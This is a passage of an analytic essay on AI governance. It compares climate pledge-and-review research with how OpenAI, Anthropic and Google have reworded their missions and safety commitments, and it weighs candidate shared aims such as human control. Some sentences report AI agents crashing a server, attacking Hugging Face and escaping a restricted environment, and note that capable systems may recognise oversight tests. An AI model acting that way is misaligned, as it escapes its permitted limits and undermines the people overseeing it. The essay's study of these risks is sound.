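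The parties adopted some narrower decisions, and around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35 percent of the energy that consumers use from electricity by 2035. But the parties could not agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, and postponed it to their next session. Without common features, it is difficult to tell whether two similar countries are promising similar efforts, because one may promise a limit on total emissions and the other a reduction in emissions per unit of economic output.

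### What review changed in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2016 experiment tested whether review makes people contribute more. They put 195 students into groups of five. Each player had five chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

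Once a group has passed 50, another €1 chip is worth €2.25 to its members. They receive 25 cents in payments and gain €2 from a smaller chance of losing €100 between them. The player who contributes the chip gets only 45 cents of this, so each player does best by keeping the chip, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

The players chose a group target, then made individual pledges, then contributed in two rounds. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either before the contributions, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

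Without grading, groups contributed about 58 chips on average, which left an 84 percent chance of the loss. Grading tended to raise the targets, and players in groups with higher targets pledged more, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant increase in contributions. The difference was largest when players graded one another at the end, with contributions 19 percent higher and the chance of the loss down to 62 percent. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

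The grades also show when a pledge earns approval. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more got better grades. Between the rounds, grades depended only on the first contribution. At the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades, because many had not kept their pledges. Governments announce pledges up to ten years before the target date, so they can gain approval long before anyone knows whether they kept them.

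A few uncooperative players greatly reduced their groups' contributions. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 members gave five or fewer in the first round, compared with 0.1 in the most successful groups. Other players saw this and cut back in the second round.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the game did not know exactly where the danger began. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) had earlier found in an experiment that groups almost always cooperated when they knew the threshold for catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was.

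The payoffs in the 2016 game help explain this. If players know that they need exactly 75 chips and they have 74, contributing the last chip costs a player €1 and saves that player €20. If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 100, the same chip reduces the player's expected loss by only 40 cents. An individual would gain from contributing only if players knew the threshold to within about 21 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line, with groups cooperating when the uncertainty was small and failing when it was large.

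A related experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Groups did worst when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. They did better when players shared the burden fairly and showed early that they would contribute.

Governments can't remove this uncertainty by agreeing on a temperature. Damage increases with each fraction of a degree, and UNEP says that passing 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". The goal gives governments a common number to plan around, but no country has reason to believe that its next tonne of emissions will cause the catastrophe. Proposals to copy pledge-and-review for AI face a similar problem, because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous.

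### Harstad's case for weaker pledges

The economist Bård Harstad has modelled pledge-and-review as a form of bargaining. Each country proposes its own contribution, and the package takes effect only if every country accepts it. If any country refuses, they start again after a delay. If everyone knew exactly how much the others disliked delay, each country could offer only what it would have done alone, and the others would still accept. But when countries are unsure how patient the others are, a low offer might lead one of them to reject the package. Each country therefore gives some weight to the others' benefits, though less than it gives to its own.

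National pledges produce smaller emissions cuts from a given group of countries than a negotiation in which members fully consider one another's benefits. Harstad's argument for pledges is that a less demanding treaty attracts more members.

A simple version shows how. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, every cut benefits them all equally, and the cost of a cut rises with its square. Call the amount that a country would cut on its own one unit. If a treaty has m members and each gives weight w to the others' benefits, each cuts 1 + w(m − 1) units. When a member leaves, it saves money but the others cut less. Staying is worthwhile as long as

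m ≤ 1 + 2/w

When each member gives full weight to the others' benefits (w = 1), the largest stable treaty has three members, each cutting three units. With a weight of 0.1, it has 21 members, also cutting three units each. Total cuts, including those by countries outside the treaty, rise from 106 units to 142. The weaker treaty achieves more because it requires less of each member for a given number of members.

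This is a reasonable argument for preferring Paris to Kyoto, but it gives little reason to expect Paris to be enough. The best outcome for the 100 countries together would be 10,000 units. The unanimity rule also only partly fits the real agreement. Most countries had submitted pledges before they adopted the treaty by consensus in 2015, so an unsatisfied government could have blocked it. In later rounds, a country's pledge stands whether or not the others approve, so a weak one no longer risks collapsing the whole package.

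A laboratory test of a simplified version suggested another advantage. Pledges took effect only if everyone approved them, so players willing to cooperate could find out who else was willing without risking anything.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Vanuatu had led the campaign for the UN General Assembly to request it. Some large emitters had argued that the Paris Agreement left the content of pledges to each government.

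The court held that governments have only limited discretion. A pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. "Highest possible ambition" is a legal standard, so a government can't meet it just by declaring that it has done its best. Governments must also make serious efforts to carry out their pledges, though a country that does so and still misses its target may not have broken the law.

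The court also treated 1.5°C as the agreement's primary temperature goal, relying on decisions the parties had made since 2015. It found that states have a separate duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, which applies even to countries outside the climate treaties. Leaving the Paris Agreement therefore does not free the United States from every obligation. A state might breach its duties by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing new exploration for them.

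The opinion is not binding, though national courts can use it when they judge a government's climate policy. The court gave no formula for a fair share, but it held that the standard for a country's pledge depends partly on its past emissions and level of development. In the three-country example, A would now find it hard to defend a claim based only on current emissions, while B and C could still defend theirs. Even if A accepted the smallest share in the table, 10 billion tonnes, the three claims would add up to 620 billion, still over the budget.

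## How AI developers have reworded and reinterpreted their missions

The International Court of Justice could tell governments what "highest possible ambition" requires because they had signed a treaty containing those words. The missions of AI companies are at least as open to interpretation as that phrase, and the companies have mostly interpreted them on their own.

A company can change what its mission requires by rewording it, reinterpreting the same words or changing who interprets them, and OpenAI has done all three. In the river example, the colonel might change the order from "get the column across" to "save what you can". The captain might keep the colonel's words but decide that "the column" means only the trucks carrying fuel. Or the army might leave the order alone and let a different officer decide what it means.

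### Nine tax filings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax filing. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's wording for 2016 to 2024 and wrote that the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
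|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits evenly and share its plans openly, without needing a financial return |
| 2018–2019 | Removed the sentence about sharing plans and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Aimed to build general-purpose AI itself, instead of helping the world build safe AI |
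| 2022–2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything to one sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Every version of OpenAI's mission statement before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form, so the last edit removed a commitment that went back to the first filing. The word "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing had included it.

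OpenAI had used almost the same words as the 2024 sentence in its public charter since April 2018, so for six filings the mission it gave the tax authority differed from the one it gave the public. It also continued to describe itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through the 2023 filing, although it had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

The verb "ensure" in the 2024 mission gives OpenAI more discretion over the means. Between 2021 and 2023 the mission was to build AI, whereas a company can ensure that AI benefits humanity by building it, by helping someone else build it, or perhaps by persuading everyone to wait. The 2024 wording also gives outsiders less to check, because it no longer mentions openness, an even spread of benefits or freedom from investors' demands.

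### The charter and the 2026 principles

OpenAI wrote its charter to guide it throughout the development of AGI. In the charter's most unusual passage, the company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

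On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He kept OpenAI's mission but left out its earlier promise to assist a rival.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity | The same |
| Meaning of AGI | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No definition |
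| Success by someone else | Counts as fulfilling the mission if OpenAI's work helped | No equivalent |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | No equivalent, but OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further |
| First duty | To humanity | No equivalent |
| Power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | Resist its concentration, through wide access and democratic decisions |
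| OpenAI's own position | Must be at the cutting edge | Buys huge amounts of compute and builds data centres to spread prosperity |
| Changing the principles | No procedure | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why |

The new commitment to collaborate is broader than the old promise in one respect, since it could apply when several developers are equally advanced and all need to slow down. But it has no trigger, and OpenAI decides when it applies. The charter gave its trigger only as an example, and OpenAI would also have judged whether a rival was safety-conscious, but an outsider could still have pressed OpenAI on whether the trigger had been met.

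Altman promised to explain changes to the principles but didn't mention the charter's promise. That promise was still on the charter page in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described its work in a public policy agenda as guided by the five new principles. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the company's restructuring, treated the promise as still in force and asked OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI thus had two official lists of principles, and only the charter covered what the company would do about a careful rival.

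### The same words with new meanings

OpenAI's mission depends on the term "AGI", which OpenAI and Microsoft also had to define for their partnership. Under a clause in that partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI. By 27 April 2026, the clause appeared to be no longer in effect.

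These definitions settled Microsoft's rights but did not replace the charter's definition. Still, once large sums depended on the meaning of AGI, the companies defined it by an amount of profit, and later by a panel's judgement, instead of by what AI could do. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable role in deciding what AGI means in the mission.

OpenAI has also come to interpret "benefits all of humanity" more specifically, as giving many people access to its AI. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers cited ChatGPT's free version and its more than 500 million users as evidence that OpenAI was delivering on its mission. Altman's 2026 principles likewise include putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Access is a real benefit and easy to count, but this interpretation is also convenient for a company that sells access,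 because growth then serves both the mission and the business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by users and leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers.

The lawyers also called the mission OpenAI's "North Star" and wrote that its founders had adopted the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But in the 2016 filing, OpenAI wrote about digital intelligence and did not mention AGI. The two aims are close, but the letter makes the mission look more fixed than it was.

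### What holds the mission in place

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares.

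Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a special class of stock gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors, however few ordinary shares it owns. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, confuses ownership with control in concluding that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change. The memorandum does not list a power for the attorney general to refuse the change, but the attorney general keeps the general authority to enforce charity law.

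This protects the wording against the company's managers and investors better than against the nonprofit's own board, which may also decide to give up its special stock. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require at least two nonprofit directors who don't sit on the company's board. OpenAI met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to an advocacy scorecard, the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so if the company asked to change its mission, most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company.

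The terms are stricter on safety. In "safety and security" matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance. The rule for directors and the committee's power to halt releases partly address Ebrahim's worry that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

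But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security matter. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed testing three days after its AI agents crashed an internal server, and shortly afterwards those agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Directors may weigh what a delay would cost investors if the decision to resume testing counts as ordinary operations, but not if it counts as a safety matter. The boundary between the two may therefore affect more decisions than the wording of the mission does.

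It is also unclear whether the memorandum requires the company to follow its charter. The memorandum describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission, and it requires the company to publish the charter but not to give notice of changes to it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had turned a charity into a profit-making business and enriched themselves. The case was the best chance so far for a court to decide what OpenAI's mission forbids. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

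The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, which concerned timing. OpenAI's lead lawyer nonetheless said the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer planned to appeal.

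A mission that changes gradually is hard to enforce, as the dispute over timing shows. Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and 2019, when the for-profit subsidiary began. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a nonprofit that still controlled the whole organization and capped its investors' profits, while one who waited for clearer evidence risked missing the deadline. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Enforcement then falls to the attorneys general, who have more authority but less reason to study every change of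 wording.

### Anthropic's pause and Google's exclusions

Anthropic has also kept its broad purpose while changing what it promises to do. Its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2021 the last phrase referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", but it is hard to name a decision that depended on the difference.

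Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set limits on the company's own work, is the more important text. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

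Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and calls the industry recommendations its "north star". Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also has commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are following the same recommendations.

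Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ a lot from its own plans. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry make misuse or theft of the model unlikely, even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to cover more of the likely threats with protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less capable models. In military terms, Anthropic turned a constraint on itself into an end state for the whole industry, and no particular developer is responsible for achieving it.

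Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company may do little good. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before keeping it had meant losing a lead. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A promise to pause matters most under competition, when a company would otherwise be tempted to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

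Two months later, Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in the company. The trust can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's list of policy updates. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public divides control between the trust and the company's founders. According to Fortune, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will have little power to push Anthropic away from its purpose and no power to hold its founders to it. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

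Google replaced its AI principles without changing its mission, which is to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. It published the original principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google replaced them with three broader principles, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and removed the list of exclusions. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

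The new text still refers to international law, human rights, and weighing benefits against risks, but the exclusions in the 2018 principles had ruled out some choices regardless of their benefits. An employee could object to a weapons contract by pointing to one line in the old text, but now has to show that the contract's risks are too great, and managers can disagree without contradicting the new text.

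### Commercial drift or learning

Ebrahim reads OpenAI's changes as a sign that it is putting profit ahead of safety. The timing supports this reading, since investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured, and OpenAI filed the shortened mission the following year. Google and Anthropic also cited competition when they gave up commitments that could have cost them business.

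OpenAI gives a different account: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." Its founders had expected donations to pay for the research, but training GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 had two years earlier. If OpenAI had kept its original structure, it might have had no influence over AGI. On this account, OpenAI dropped a method that no longer worked and kept its purpose, as the captain did at the ruined bridge.

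The argument that developers reinterpreted their missions because they learned something is strongest for openness. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, so it had given a reason in advance that did not depend on money. Commercial secrecy may have mattered too, but a lab that learned that a powerful model can be dangerous in the wrong hands would have had good reason to publish less.

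The direction of the changes gives some support to the drift reading. A company that was only learning should sometimes find that it had promised too little. OpenAI did add "safely" in 2022, and Anthropic strengthened its trust. But the larger voluntary changes removed promises about openness, freedom from investors, pausing and weapons, all of which limited what the companies could sell or how fast they could move. OpenAI accepted its strictest safety terms when two attorneys general could have blocked its restructuring. The founders may have promised too much when they knew little, in which case later corrections would also mostly loosen their promises. Even then, one would expect a company to replace a failed promise with one that served the same purpose better. Anthropic's conditional commitments are the closest any of the three has come to doing so.

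In their explanations, OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that the company's purpose is good, that it can serve that purpose only from the frontier, and that whatever keeps it there therefore serves the purpose. This may be true in a particular case, but as a general rule it lets a company justify almost anything a competitor would do, much as some German generals used the order "to destroy the enemy" to justify ignoring the rest of their orders. The promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival was valuable because it described a case in which fulfilling its mission would require OpenAI to stop competing.

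### A test for an empty mission

One way to test a mission is to describe, in advance, something the company might be tempted to do that would breach it. If nobody can think of an example, the mission may still inspire people, but it doesn't constrain them. This is how four kinds of conduct fare under OpenAI's texts:

| Would this be a breach? | 2016 filing | One-sentence mission | Charter | 2025 terms |
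|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping plans and capabilities secret | Yes | No | No | No |
| Racing a careful rival that is close to AGI | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Letting investors' returns influence a safety decision | Probably | Not clearly | Probably | Yes |
| Reserving all of AGI's benefits for shareholders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-sentence mission clearly forbids only the last, which no company would admit to and which even a limited free product would disprove. Almost everything else that might restrain OpenAI is in the charter and the 2025 terms. Google and Anthropic likewise used exclusions and promised pauses to rule out specific conduct that their broad purposes allowed. A company can therefore keep the wording of its mission but remove most of the mission's force by changing the documents around it. Governments can do something similar with the Sustainable Development Goals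 by choosing the ones that suit their existing plans.

The problem with a long list of prohibitions is that some would become obsolete, and the company would have good reasons to change them. For example, OpenAI's early promise to share its capabilities openly could now be dangerous to keep. It would be better to have a few prohibitions, each with its reason and the circumstances in which the company would reconsider it. Someone other than the company's managers should decide whether those circumstances have arisen.

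A sentence OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 does better on this test than its mission. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would prefer not to create superintelligence at all if it meant humanity would lose "control over its own future". That sentence names an outcome OpenAI would give up its central project to avoid. There is also some evidence that the company will make sacrifices, since it says it suspended work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't give a first limit or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

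Humanity might also discover a breach of that sentence only after losing control, when establishing fault would not help. OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An outside inspector could test that before a release if the company had already agreed what counts as monitoring and given the inspector access to the model.

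## What a minimal shared intent for advanced AI could say

OpenAI wrote its sentence about human control for itself and can reinterpret or withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. A minimal shared intent would have to work for rival labs, governments and researchers. Several groups have proposed aims that could serve as one, though most weren't trying to write something everyone could adopt.

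### Five criteria

A minimal shared intent needs wording that parties with different wider aims can accept. One lab may mainly want profit, another may want to cure diseases, and a government may want security against its rivals. They can accept the wording for different reasons, but none should have to give up its main aim.

The wording also has to rule something out. As with a company's mission, someone should be able to describe in advance a tempting act that would breach it.

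People must be able to see problems while they can still fix them. The colonel could count trucks all afternoon, but a loss of control over AI might become obvious only once it was permanent.

The intent should stay the same when facts change. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would go out of date when someone found a more efficient way to train, much as the order to hold the bridge did when the bridge fell.

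Finally, the intent should leave the method open, because nobody yet knows which methods will work.

These criteria are in tension. The most widely acceptable wording tends to rule out the least. Inspectors find it easiest to check whether a lab followed a set procedure, but an intent that prescribes procedures no longer leaves the method open.

### Existential security

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. For AI, this means the risk is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully.

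The risk has to be negligible because even a small one adds up if it never goes away. If the annual risk of catastrophe is always r, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − r)^T. At 1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a century. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 90 percent for a century but only 37 percent for a thousand years. If the risk instead started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 82 percent. Steady improvement therefore helps a great deal, but it still leaves a risk of about 18 percent, which few people would choose to accept.

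Almost anyone could agree to this aim, but people who share it have proposed conflicting ways to reach it. Some want a worldwide moratorium on AI beyond a certain level. Others would build one well-controlled AI system that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, or try to develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. A government pursuing the moratorium would be trying to shut down a lab building the single system. Kluck and Bülow also shared an aim in 1914, but their plans for achieving it conflicted.

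The aim is also nearly impossible to check. From experience alone, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk was below 0.1 percent. Any earlier answer has to rely on expert estimates, which differ widely.

A worldwide dictatorship might also keep the risk from AI negligible. Supporters of existential security can exclude that outcome by adding that people must remain free to choose among different futures, but then the aim depends on more than risk.

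### Avoiding three harms

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares nine views about how to get through the transition to powerful AI. The views differ over how much governments should be involved, how far to centralize AI development, and how rival states should deal with one another. All are meant to address three severe risks: takeover by misaligned AI systems, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power in its own hands.

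Delaney and colleagues use these harms to compare strategies and don't propose them as a shared intent. The list could still serve as one, since people with very different strategies already accept it. It also leads to some practical agreement, because better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine views. But a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under views aimed at preserving an international balance of power.

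The list is much less useful when reducing one harm increases another. Suppose a government is considering merging its country's labs into a single project. The merger would end the race among those labs, which might make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely. It would also put enormous power in a few hands and could alarm rival states enough to make war more likely. Two officials who both want to avoid all three harms could vote opposite ways. The list would have to rank the harms to pass Bungay's test, and rivals would find that ranking much harder to accept than the list.

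Concentration of power is the only one of the harms that outsiders would have much warning of. It may happen slowly enough for them to notice who controls the largest data centres, but a takeover or a war might be well under way before anyone could be sure of it.

### Humans keeping control of AI

Governments have come closest to adopting human control as a common aim. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which includes the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. In November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime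 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Some rival labs have signed a similar but weaker statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI alongside six governments. They agreed to work on a common framework for managing risks from frontier models, including loss of control. Google and the Chinese labs were not on the list that day.

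"Control" appeals partly because it can mean several things. It may mean that a person can switch a system off, that a person approves each important decision, or that humanity as a whole still decides where it is going. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would have control in the narrowest sense, and humanity may never have had the last kind.

Burnham's proposal includes a more useful version, in which AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A lab would breach that standard by running a system whose failures its staff couldn't detect. Inspectors could test compliance in advance by planting a hidden fault in a system and seeing whether the staff notice and stop the system.

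Such tests are less reassuring for very capable systems, which may recognize them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful AI. This makes control hard to demonstrate, but a lab that can't demonstrate it at least has a warning before going further. Trying to measure whether existential risk is negligible can't provide a comparable warning.

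The word "always" could also cause problems. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, raises the possibility that people will one day choose to let trustworthy AI run parts of government and be happy with the results. Permanent human control would forbid that. An intent for the transition could avoid the question by requiring only that people can take back whatever they hand over.

### No superintelligence until two conditions hold

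The October 2025 superintelligence statement proposes a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that the Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

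The statement names a specific act that some companies are attempting, so it rules out more than the other candidates. It also includes a reason and a condition for when it stops applying, which the companies' abandoned promises mostly lacked. If researchers solve the safety problem, nobody has to rewrite the text.

A lab whose purpose is to build superintelligence would find the Future of Life Institute's statement hard to accept, because the lab would have to stop working directly towards that goal. Yet OpenAI's own sentence about human control also makes building superintelligence depend on safety. The institute wants scientists and the public to decide whether it is safe, whereas OpenAI has named nobody outside the company to decide.

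An American poll released by the institute provides some evidence of public support for the prohibition, with 64 percent saying that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first.

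Even signatories read the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A lab could continue towards superintelligence under Russell's reading by working to satisfy the conditions, but should stop under the other. Stewart suspected that national armies similarly disagreed about what an intent means.

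The prohibition is hard to check in time because its definition describes what a finished system can do, which a lab may not know until after training. Regulators would need an earlier signal, such as computing power or intermediate test results, and would have to keep revising it as methods changed.

### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill wants a more positive aim. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) introduces the term and defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People don't need to know what that future is. MacAskill compares them to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who should move to higher ground to survey the terrain even if they don't yet know where to go.

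He contrasts this with utopianism, which chooses an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and MacAskill expects ours would too. He also contrasts his approach with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of protopianism but thinks the transition to superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once. People will have to decide what to prioritise, for example whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and better coordinated.

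MacAskill describes viatopia by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might similarly want material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk, whatever future its members prefer. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. The "long reflection", which he and Ord proposed earlier, is one version of viatopia, in which a society safe from calamity takes time to work out what a good life is.

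Viatopia is attractive as a purpose because it explains what safety is for. But MacAskill calls his list provisional, and it doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down AI, the choice he uses to argue against piecemeal engineering. Abundance is a reason to speed up, low catastrophic risk is a reason to slow down, and he doesn't rank them. A piecemeal reformer would also want most of what is on the list. The two approaches differ most clearly on irreversible fixes. If a government could end a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks by giving one company permanent control of all computing, a piecemeal reformer might agree, but someone aiming for viatopia should refuse because it would rule out too many futures.

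Arel argues that labs, governments and the public could all come to accept viatopia, because most people are content once their main needs are met and advanced AI could meet those needs for everyone. Arel also notes that the heads of several labs signed principles in 2017 about making AI beneficial and sharing its benefits widely. That is weak evidence, given how many of their companies' later promises have changed. Arel's hope that viatopia would "gently encourage" society to converge on a wiser and more moral world may be a deeper problem. A government or church that already has a view of the good life could reasonably object to someone else's plan for improving it.

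### How the candidates compare

These ratings are judgements, and the row on human control assumes the version in which people can detect failures and step in.

| Candidate | Acceptable to parties with different aims | Rules something out | Checkable in time | Stable as facts change | Silent on method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Mostly | Little, without an agreed risk level | No | Yes | Yes, even between opposed routes |
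| Avoiding three harms | Yes, if unranked | Only clear cases | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Human control | Many governments and some labs accept similar wording | Yes | Partly, and less so for more capable systems | Yes, if limited to the transition | Mostly |
| No superintelligence until conditions are met | Not to labs set on building it | Yes | Only with an earlier signal | Yes, though the signal would change | On safety research, but not on whether to build |
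| Viatopia | Possibly | Irreversible choices, but little else yet | No | Yes | Yes |

### A test case: handing AI research to AI

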